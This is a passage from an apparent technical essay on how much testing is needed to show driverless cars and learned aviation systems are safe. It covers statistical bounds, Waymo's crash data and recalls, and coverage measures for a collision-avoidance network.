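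The early records were too short even for common outcomes. Kalra and Paddock report that Google's 1.3 million miles included 11 crashes, two of which injured someone. With two events, the numerator of the bound is 6.3, so the record was compatible with a rate as high as about 480 injury crashes per 100 million miles, over six times the human figure for reported injuries. The human figures are also less reliable for minor events. One study suggests that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported, and correcting for this doubles the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. A developer who counts every scratch and compares the total with police-reported crashes will make the cars look worse than they are.

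Disengagements, when a test driver takes over from the software, are even more common, and California requires companies to report them. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, analysed 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's testing and estimated that the next would come after about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. The large number of events made this estimate possible, but Zhao and colleagues warn against using it as a measure of safety. Disengagements can help a company plan its tests, but they are a poor substitute for counting harm because a company can reduce them by encouraging its drivers to intervene less. As the software improves, drivers may also come to trust it too much and miss moments when they should take over.

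### Adding evidence from before the road test

The RAND calculation leaves out everything engineers learned about a car before it reached the road. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior, which is a degree of belief stated before the test, and updates it with the results. But when the data contain few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and assessors can seldom justify the complete probability distribution that the method needs.

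In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) develop conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial prior belief from the assessor, such as "I am 90% sure that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver". Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the lowest final confidence in the claim being assessed. For a test without deaths, that distribution gives a 90% chance that the car is exactly 100 times safer and a 10% chance that it is very slightly more dangerous than a human driver. The 10% goes to a slightly more dangerous car because, of all the cars worse than a human driver, it is the most likely to finish the test without a death.

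The arithmetic is short. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car meets the goal, and 95% confidence corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.1. Let *p* be the human death rate and ε a rate 100 times lower. A clean record of *n* miles is e^(*n*(*p* − ε)) times as likely from the good car as from the bad one. Setting this equal to 2.1 gives

*n* = ln(2.1) / 0.0000000108 ≈ 69 million miles,

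a quarter of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who begins only 10% sure that the car meets the goal needs 476 million miles.

The required mileage depends heavily on the prior. By the same formula, an assessor who begins 50% sure needs 273 million miles, almost exactly RAND's figure, and one who begins 95% sure needs none. The method therefore shortens the test only for assessors who already think the car is probably 100 times safer than a person. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a separate safety system that brings the car to a safe stop and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. Such a system could reasonably support some confidence, but it would have to catch nearly every dangerous mistake to justify 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement. In their 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues call the problem of supporting strong enough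 prior beliefs unsolved.

Under this method, one death during the test also raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion, far more than the 435 million that the ordinary bound requires after one death. The increase is so large because the prior allows the good car's death rate to be as low as one in a million billion miles. If the good car is that safe, a single death is strong evidence that the car being tested is the bad one. An assessor who could justify a less extreme lower limit on that rate would need fewer miles.

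The method is more useful for less demanding targets. Suppose a farm vehicle must fail less than once in 1,000 miles, and the assessor is 90% sure that it fails less than once in 10,000. The vehicle needs about 830 failure-free miles, compared with about 3,000 under the zero-failure bound.

All these figures assume that the outcome of each mile is independent of the others. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to assessors who doubt this. It finds that observing some failures can let confidence eventually approach certainty. A plausible reason is that a car might drive many miles without failures because it stayed in easy conditions, while scattered failures are evidence that the test included difficult ones.

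### Making rare events common in simulation

Miles accumulate much faster in simulation than on roads. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion autonomous miles, compared with about 20 million driven on public roads, according to Zhao and colleagues. The simulated total exceeds the 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed to estimate the death rate precisely. However, a simulator that faithfully copies ordinary traffic spends nearly all its time on situations that pose no danger.

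In 2023, Feng and colleagues introduced a way around this called dense reinforcement learning, which their group at the University of Michigan has since built into an open-source simulator, *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The simulator starts from a model of normal traffic fitted to recorded driving and adds dangerous behaviours, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Each behaviour has a condition that triggers it and a probability that matches how often it happens in reality. For example, a rear-end collision becomes possible when a vehicle is within 20 metres of another travelling at least 5 metres per second slower. A learned program then decides when to make these behaviours more frequent, so the car under test meets far more danger per mile.

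The tester has to correct for the simulator's extra danger to recover the real crash rate. Suppose a dangerous lane change happens once in a million opportunities on real roads and once in a hundred in the simulator. Each resulting crash then counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. The corrected rate is right on average. Sun and colleagues report that the method estimates crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If the same gain applied to deaths, 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000.

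The correction depends on accurate real-world frequencies. If the dangerous lane change happens five times as often as the tester believes, the estimated number of crashes from lane changes will be five times too low, however many miles the simulator runs. The estimate also omits any danger missing from both the traffic model and the list. Sun and colleagues adjust the simulated accident rate to match real crash statistics, which guards against an unrealistic total. But those statistics come mostly from human drivers, and a driverless car may have different accidents, for instance because a camera misreads a reflection. The simulator leaves such errors to separate software that imitates the car's sensors, and that software also needs validation.

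Accelerated simulation reduces the number of road miles needed but replaces statistical uncertainty with uncertainty about the simulator. It works well for finding faults and comparing versions of a car. An absolute claim about deaths still requires checking the simulator against real crashes, and serious crashes are rare.

### Why a software change reopens the count

The zero-failure bound assumes that the system doesn't change, but developers of driverless cars keep changing the software, and they are most likely to change it after a serious crash. In the journal version of the RAND study, though not in the report, Kalra and Paddock write that cars will probably improve during a test lasting several years, but that proving them safe may then take even more miles because the technology will have changed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires all the testing behind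 a reliability claim to use the same version of the software.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that a fleet of 10,000 cars could drive the required 275 million miles in six weeks, though a company would have to put them on the road before it had the evidence. If the company updates the software every week, each version gets only about 42 million miles. A week without a death would then show only that the death rate is below about 7 per 100 million miles, more than six times the human rate. Koopman's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) lists software updates, perhaps weekly ones, and continual changes in the conditions on the road among the main threats to the RAND approach.

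An update can introduce a new fault, which is a reason to discard all earlier miles after each one, even though this seems excessive when most updates change little and developers intend them as improvements. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad correction can do. They see no way to gain confidence in a correction except to run the software for a long time and see no failure from it. Growth models project the past trend, so they cannot show that the latest change has broken it until another failure occurs.

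Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of an earlier version's driving record an assessor can count toward a new version. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough for 95% confidence under the strong prior described above. If the assessor is certain that version B is no more dangerous, the whole record counts for B, and B needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, B needs another 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 80% sure, B needs about 170 million, more than version A needed from the start.

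Zhao and colleagues call the last figure an apparent paradox. It arises because the assessor had direct reason to believe that version A was very safe, but knows only that version B is probably no worse than A. The conservative method puts the remaining 20% of doubt on the worst possibility, that A was nearly perfect and B is slightly worse than a human driver. A's clean record cannot reduce that doubt, so B has to be driven enough miles without failure to reduce it. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

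A developer could try to avoid the restart by keeping the simple safety system fixed while the learned driving software changes. If the safety system prevented nearly all accidents by itself, the car's overall death rate might stay roughly constant across versions. Zhao and colleagues accept this only as a first approximation, because new driving software makes different mistakes, and the safety system may be worse at catching them.

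## What Waymo's driverless miles showed and missed

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That is almost as far as the 275 million death-free miles in the RAND calculation. Over that distance the cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. But they also drove past stopped school buses, blocked streets during a power cut, and entered flooded roads and closed freeway work zones, failures that were hard to foresee from the crash statistics.

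### The crash record

Waymo's most detailed figures run to March 2026 and cover 220.6 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's Safety Impact page compares the company's crashes, regardless of fault, with a human benchmark, which is an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in this table follow from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

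| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 50 | about 3 | 94% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 371 | about 66 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 863 | about 156 | 82% |

The gap between 3 serious crashes and the 50 expected is too wide for chance to explain. The same method that gives 6.3 for two events puts the 95% upper limit on the average at 7.8 for three, which is still 84% below 50. Detecting an improvement this large in serious injuries takes far fewer miles than detecting the 20% improvement in deaths that Kalra and Paddock considered. The update to June 2026 changed little, with reductions of 95% for serious crashes and 82% for injury crashes.

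The improvement varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 13 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 340. In front-to-rear collisions they had 73 against 139, so these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of the more severe ones, another vehicle probably hit the Waymo car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied driverless cars from several companies and found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit them about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead.

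### What the record says about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road. The driver of an oncoming car then hit the motorcyclist and fled.

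Even if that was the only death, the record would be compatible with a death rate of up to 1.7 per 100 million miles (4.7 divided by the distance), well above the national figure for human drivers. The comparison is rough because the national figure includes freeways and Waymo's miles do not.

Indirect evidence also makes a lower death rate plausible for Waymo. Speeding, drunk driving and distraction are leading causes of fatal crashes, and Waymo's cars avoid all three. Its researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the simulation covers only fatal crashes that human drivers had, so it can't reveal a new kind that only a driverless car would cause.

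### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo must report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. It calculates the crash rate for human drivers from police records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles in that rate, and it leaves out freeways because it has driven few miles on them.

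The benchmark counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi company's records resemble the per-driver figure, because they include its own miles but not the other car's. Comparing them with the one-in-200 figure would make the robotaxis look twice as dangerous as they are. Nationally, the human rate per million miles is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 vehicles in crashes.

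Waymo then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary within a city. Finally, it raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes not reported to the police, which NHTSA puts at 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.9 to about 2.7 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be 73%, compared with 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers.

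The benchmark does not adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages, although crashes are more frequent late at night. The comparison also does not cover snow, which the five areas rarely get.

### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body of the American car insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS removed duplicate reports and incidents in which the automation was off or no real crash had happened, then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. Of 736 crashes across all companies, 22% met that standard, including 64 with a driverless Waymo.

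TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own analysis. The analysis was independent, but it relied on crash reports and mileage from Waymo.

The result also depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report. Jang applied a written standard to the same kind of reports and found that about 27% qualified or might have qualified. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, its rate would still be about 61% below the human rate.

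| City | Waymo miles to March 2026 | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Police-reportable crashes against human drivers, IIHS, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 80.6 million | 0.57 | 2.03 | 72% | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 67.1 million | 0.70 | 7.25 | 90% | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | 0.91 | 2.42 | 62% | 71% lower |
| Austin | 15.8 million | 0.70 | 3.35 | 79% | 4% higher |
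| Atlanta | 5.4 million | 0.93 | 6.60 | 86% | not studied |

In Austin, where Waymo began limited operation in 2024, IIHS found no reduction and warned that the sample was small. A figure like "4% higher" can come from very few crashes. For example, Waymo's rate would be about that much higher if it had two crashes over a distance in which human drivers would be expected to have 1.9. A fleet with a third of the human crash rate would still have two or more crashes over that distance about one time in seven. The later record of 79% fewer injury crashes over 15.8 million miles suggests that the first result was mostly chance, although Waymo calculated the later figure itself and it covers a different outcome.

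San Francisco's results are harder to interpret because the 35% and 90% reductions cover different periods and kinds of crash, and the 90% figure depends on a benchmark more than three times as high as Phoenix's. Waymo's injury rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does, so the benchmark largely determines which city appears to have the largest reduction. But halving San Francisco's benchmark would still leave a reduction of about 81%.

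### Objections to the comparison

Some critics object that the average human driver is too easy a standard. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that comparing new cars full of sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. It also points to a study of insurance claims with the insurer Swiss Re that used newer cars as a second benchmark. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars overall.

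That is good evidence that the age of the cars doesn't explain most of the gain, although the injury figure rests on only two claims. Emergency braking is also unlikely to explain most of it. Waymo says such braking halves front-to-rear collisions, which are about a quarter of all crashes, but does little at intersections, where Waymo's own reduction is largest. The insurance study does not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo concedes that a benchmark of unimpaired drivers would be valuable but says nobody has reliable figures for how many miles they drive.

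Another objection is that robotaxis often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Jang found that the car was empty in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 14% of those with an empty car, 44% of those with an occupied car, and 66% of those with a human driver. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap in injuries per crash between driverless cars and human drivers.

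Waymo answers that its count includes people outside the car, and that airbag crashes, which don't depend on passengers, have fallen just as much. The airbag figure is strong evidence that the cars crash less. Empty seats probably do explain part of the drop in injuries. If full cars raised Waymo's injury rate in the proportion Jang found, the reduction would be about 72%. If the correction for unreported crashes were also dropped, the reduction would be about 58%, which is still a large improvement.

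Waymo's totals also mix many software versions. The company says that recent miles dominate because the fleet has grown, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part. It assesses each new version in a separate review before release. Outsiders cannot check how versions differ, because about 99% of recent federal crash reports carry the same version label. The pooled record is therefore good evidence of how the fleet has performed so far, but weaker evidence of how future versions will perform.

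Koopman, quoted by Infobae, objects that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo's reply answers only part of this objection. The crash rate includes crashes in which someone runs into a Waymo stopped in the road, but it leaves out cases where a Waymo stops in front of an ambulance and nobody hits it.

### Stopped school buses

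American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash or its stop arm is out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools documented six. In one violation, the car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing.

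The failures involved a common situation, encountering a school bus. Austin and Atlanta were comparatively new to Waymo, together supplying less than a tenth of its miles to March 2026. But nobody has shown that the location caused the failures, and schools elsewhere may have watched for violations less closely. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* notes that Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. The violations therefore did not raise Waymo's crash rates.

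Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall covering over 3,000 vehicles in December. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the update had worked, because most of the school bus incidents it had identified came afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that a query is not a finding and that the total number of incidents is not public.

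Without that total, outsiders can't tell whether the update helped. Waymo drove over 90 million miles in the first half of 2026, so the number of violations could have risen while the rate per mile fell. If NHTSA's dates are right, though, the update did not remove the fault. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026.

The software may not be the only cause. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, describes a car that stopped behind a bus in January 2026 and then drove on because a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present. If that account is accurate, testing the car without its remote workers would have missed the failure.

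### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. The waiting cars added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service.

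Waymo's cars had encountered dark signals before, and the company had handled smaller outages with the same procedure, which it had designed when its fleet was smaller. This was the first time so many cars had encountered dark signals at once.

Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help once every 50 hours. Remote staff receive 20 requests an hour, so a team that can answer 60 an hour has plenty of spare capacity. If a blackout causes every car to need help within the first hour, the team answers 60 requests and 940 cars are still waiting. A test with ten cars in the same blackout would not reveal the problem, because the team could answer all ten requests.

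The 7,000 crossings provide plenty of evidence about how a single car handles a dark signal, but only one observation of how the fleet handles a blackout. Adding up miles as if they were independent hides this, because the cars share software, remote staff and a power grid. Many can therefore hesitate at once, whereas a human driver who hesitates at a dark signal doesn't make thousands of others hesitate.

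Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the company manages each car independently. He speculates that a poor system for deciding which requests for remote assistance to answer first may have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. Smith considers such a blackout unusual but foreseeable, and he and a colleague had already called for emergency planning that covered overwhelmed remote assistants. Waymo could have examined this failure beforehand by simulating the whole fleet.

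### Flooded roads

On 30 April 2026, Waymo filed a recall of 3,791 cars after storms in San Antonio, Texas. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, the software could let a car slow and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road. Waymo restricted driving in bad weather and sent an interim update while it worked on a full remedy. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

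Both the place and the weather were new. About 90% of Waymo's miles to March 2026 came from Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area, and San Antonio was not among the five areas in its safety analysis. Another hundred million miles in Phoenix would have revealed little about how the cars behave on a flooded Texas highway. Storms are also seasonal, so even a local test could miss them if it ran in dry months.

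### Closed freeway work zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area. Waymo paused freeway service in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports. Waymo's federal filing described more than a dozen such incidents.

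Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways, which were a new part of the operating domain, so the published reductions offered no evidence about freeway driving. The federal crash reports would not have helped either. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* notes that they contained no Phoenix incidents related to freeway construction, even though the recall included some such incidents in that city.

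Waymo resumed freeway service in July. According to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, three Waymos entered an active closure on Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

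CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) quotes the department calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Three cars made the same mistake at the same closure, which suggests a shared fault. Counting them as three independent failures would overstate the evidence they provide about other closures.

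### How a low crash rate can coexist with a systematic failure

The department's order can be justified even if Waymo's safety record is accurate. Suppose a fleet has 0.7 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary traffic, against 3.9 for human drivers. These rates are close to Waymo's real figures, but the rest of the example is invented. Suppose also that the cars encounter a closed work zone once every 100,000 miles and drive into it every time, injuring someone in one of every 50 entries.

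In a million miles, the fleet enters ten work zones and causes 0.2 extra injury crashes. Its overall injury crash rate rises from 0.7 to 0.9 per million miles, which is still 77% below the human rate. The average barely shows that the cars failed at every work zone they met, because work zones are rare and most entries hurt nobody. A tester would find the failure by counting entries instead of injuries.

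Someone choosing between a robotaxi and an average driver for a random trip has good reason to care about the overall rate, but a construction worker behind the barrier has more reason to care about how often cars enter work zones, which increases as the fleet grows. At Waymo's current four million miles a week, the cars in the example would enter 40 work zones a week. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles also tripled in a year as the company added cars, even though its crash rate per million miles was falling.

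### How evidence from old cities can count in a new one

When robotaxis arrive in a new city, an insurer has to set a price before they have a local record. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, starts from credibility weighting, a standard actuarial method that mixes a city's own crash rate with the average of all cities:

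estimate = *Z* × own rate + (1 − *Z*) × average rate, where *Z* = *w*/(*w* + *K*).

*w* is the distance driven in the city. *K* is larger when rates fluctuate more within a city and smaller when the cities' true rates differ more. A city with no miles is assigned the average rate, and its own record counts for more as it accumulates miles.

Jang used 648 Waymo crashes of all severities, from June 2025 to April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. Waymo's cars had 10.15 crashes per million miles in Austin and 5.59 overall. With only 7.3 million miles, Austin's own rate got a weight of 0.115, so its estimate was 0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59, or about 6.1 crashes per million miles. Phoenix, with 46.6 million miles, had a weight of 0.455. These weights imply a *K* of about 56 million miles, the distance at which a city's own rate gets half the weight.

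Jang left Atlanta out of the study. With the same *K*, Atlanta's 5.4 million miles would give it a weight of about 0.09, so an insurer would estimate its crash rate almost entirely from other cities. The Atlanta record is still useful, because showing that a rate is far below the human one takes much less data than measuring it precisely. The cars had about five injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 35, a difference far too large to be due to chance. They had about one airbag crash where human drivers would have had 16.

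Serious crashes are too rare to support a conclusion from Waymo's Atlanta miles alone. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had none there, while a typical driver would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time (e^−1.2). Waymo would need about 13 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash to show from that record, at 95% confidence, that its rate there is below the human one. The claim that it has fewer serious crashes in Atlanta therefore depends on data from the other four areas, and on Atlanta being like them in the ways that affect crash risk. The injury figures were convincing but did not rule out a systematic fault. Schools in Atlanta and one other city recorded Waymo cars passing stopped school buses.

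Jang tries to measure how alike cities are, using road layouts, population and past crashes by human drivers. On a scale where 1 means identical, Boston scores 0.87 with San Francisco, and Denver scores 0.76 with Austin. When estimating the crash rate in a new city, the method gives the most weight to the cities it resembles. Before any driving in Miami, the method gives a range of 0.05 to 11 crashes per million miles there, which is too wide to be much use for setting a price.

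Jang's central estimates for the new cities, between 0.7 and 1.2, also look too low, because every city in the data had a rate of at least 2.9. This is probably because the formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. For the version involved in nearly all the crashes, that effect multiplies the rate by about six.

To test the approach, Jang hid each of the four cities in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Allowing crash rates to differ between cities worked far better than assuming one rate for all, but using the similarity scores worked no better than ignoring them. In simulations where the scores were correct by design, reliably detecting their advantage over a simpler measure of similarity took about twelve cities. The claim that San Francisco's record is a better guide to Boston than Phoenix's record is therefore reasonable but untested.

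Jang also acknowledges that scores built partly from human crashes may miss dangers specific to driverless cars, such as construction zones and emergency vehicles. Two cities with similar streets and human crash rates can still mark a closed ramp differently.

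## Counting operating conditions: an aircraft collision-avoidance function

Waymo's miles were good evidence about ordinary driving but poor evidence about conditions its cars had rarely met. Developers can also judge whether testing is enough by listing the conditions in the operating domain and counting how many the tests have covered. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers of learned systems to provide this kind of evidence.

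Objective DM-08 in EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning calls for "coverage of the whole ODD [operational design domain] by the test data set". The test data must be complete, covering all relevant combinations of conditions, and representative, with conditions in the right proportions. Objective LM-16 provides for tests of every pair of parameters. Under LM-12, quoted in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), developers should verify that the trained model is stable across the whole domain. A developer who moves an approved system to new computing hardware can reuse much of the earlier evidence, but DM-08 and LM-16 apply again each time.

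The guidance does not specify how to measure completeness or representativeness, or how much of either is enough. From 2022 to 2024, EASA's MLEAP project used about €1.5 million of EU funding to look for concrete ways to meet these objectives. In 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply those specifications to particular areas of aviation.

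A team at the German Aerospace Center still considers the problem of demonstrating coverage in practice largely unsolved, and has tried its own measures on a collision-avoidance system. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) covers representativeness, and its companion study, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), covers completeness.

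### Cutting the domain into combinations

The system warns pilots about another aircraft, the intruder, and tells them how to avoid it. It consists of two neural networks, one for vertical advice such as "climb" or "descend" and one for horizontal advice. Both are proof-of-concept versions of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance standards. Each network takes only a few numbers as input, so its domain is far easier to list than a camera-based system's.

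The vertical network has five inputs. In the completeness study, Stefani and colleagues cut the range of each into intervals, called bins.

| Input to the vertical network | Range | Bins | Bins after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the intruder | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
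| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | nine possible values | 9 | 1 |

Multiplying the original bin counts gives 55,296,000 combinations. The team dropped the previous advice as a variable, which the network uses to keep its advice consistent from one moment to the next. It also fixed the intruder's vertical rate, because the intruders in its simulations always flew level. That left 192,000 combinations.

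The team then removed combinations that it judged irrelevant to safety, such as those in which the aircraft were too far apart in altitude to collide before passing each other. An aircraft climbing at 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, can close a gap of 533 feet in ten seconds. The team counted a vertical separation below 100 feet as a near collision, so ten seconds before passing, only aircraft within about 633 feet of each other in altitude matter. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 combinations.

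The available data, 1.97 million recorded moments from earlier simulations, covered 2,001 of those combinations, or 2.6%. Before the last reduction, the data had covered 6,455 of 192,000, so the team considered more than two-thirds of the covered combinations irrelevant. Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, so the low figure is not evidence against the networks. But it shows that a large test can still miss most combinations, because successive moments of one encounter resemble each other and millions of them can fall into the same few thousand combinations. The method also lists the missing combinations, which developers can turn into new simulations.

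Stefani and colleagues say that their final reduction loses no combination relevant to safety. This claim is convincing for the altitude limit, which follows from physics. It is weaker for aircraft that are moving apart, because they are safe only if they keep moving apart. For example, the network could wrongly tell a pilot who is climbing away from an intruder to descend towards it, and the study removed the combination in which that fault begins. The earlier decision to fix the intruder's vertical rate also left out every encounter with a climbing or descending intruder.

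Even full coverage would provide little information about how often the system fails. A combination counts as covered after one test, and by the zero-failure formula, one success shows only that the failure rate is at most 95%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% in each combination takes about 300 failure-free tests of each, or 23 million in all. Stefani and colleagues therefore describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

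### Pairs and triples

Most operating domains have many more parameters than this one. Twenty parameters with five values each have 5^20, or about 95 trillion, combinations. A simulator that ran a million tests per second would need three years to cover them all.

Combinatorial testing covers every combination of values for any few conditions, instead of every combination for all of them. There are 190 ways to choose two conditions out of 20, and each choice has 25 pairs of values, so there are only 4,750 pairs to cover. There are 1,140 ways to choose three conditions, each with 125 triples of values, which makes 142,500 triples. Every test sets all 20 conditions, so it covers 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

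Even random tests get through the pairs quickly. A random test contains a given pair of values with probability 1/25, so after *n* tests the expected number of missing pairs is

4,750 × (24/25)^*n*,

which falls below one after 208 tests. The same calculation gives about 1,480 tests for triples. A program that chooses the tests carefully needs fewer.

The case for testing only small combinations of conditions comes from conventional software. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which interactions among six or fewer factors were enough to trigger most failures. But 20 conditions with five values each still have about 606 million six-way combinations, and random testing would take about 316,000 tests to cover them. That is feasible in a simulator but probably not in flight tests.

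It is unclear whether the same pattern holds for learned systems. Chandrasekaran and colleagues list many uses of combinatorial testing on learned models, but these do not establish how many factors usually interact in a failure. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, give two examples from driving. In one, a camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, a combination of two factors. In the other, three factors (the angle of the car, rain and the direction of the sun) combined to make sensors miss street signs, lane markings and pedestrians. These examples are suggestive, but people explaining an accident tend to name a few causes even if others contributed.

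A conventional program often fails because a few explicit conditions send it down a faulty branch, whereas a neural network adds up weighted contributions from all its inputs, so many small influences can together produce an error. Image classifiers fail this way when someone changes thousands of pixels very slightly. A network's failures might still follow a simpler pattern when testers describe them by operating conditions, such as rain, glare and speed, rather than by pixels.

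With all five inputs and the original bins, the collision-avoidance system's vertical network has 19,280 pairs of values to cover, compared with 55 million full combinations, but covering every pair can still miss a collision. Suppose an aircraft is 1,000 feet above an intruder in level flight and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, with 20 seconds to closest approach. It will descend 1,000 feet in that time and meet the intruder. Any two of those three values also occur together in harmless encounters, so a test set could contain all three pairs without containing the collision. The pairwise coverage anticipated in EASA's LM-16 would therefore be a weak check on this function unless testers added dangerous combinations like this one.

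### The right conditions in the wrong proportions

A test set can cover every condition and still give a misleading average if it contains too much of one condition and too little of another. In the representativeness study, Stefani and colleagues compared the simulation data with a target distribution for each input. They would have preferred to derive the targets from real flights, but used expert judgement for this demonstration.

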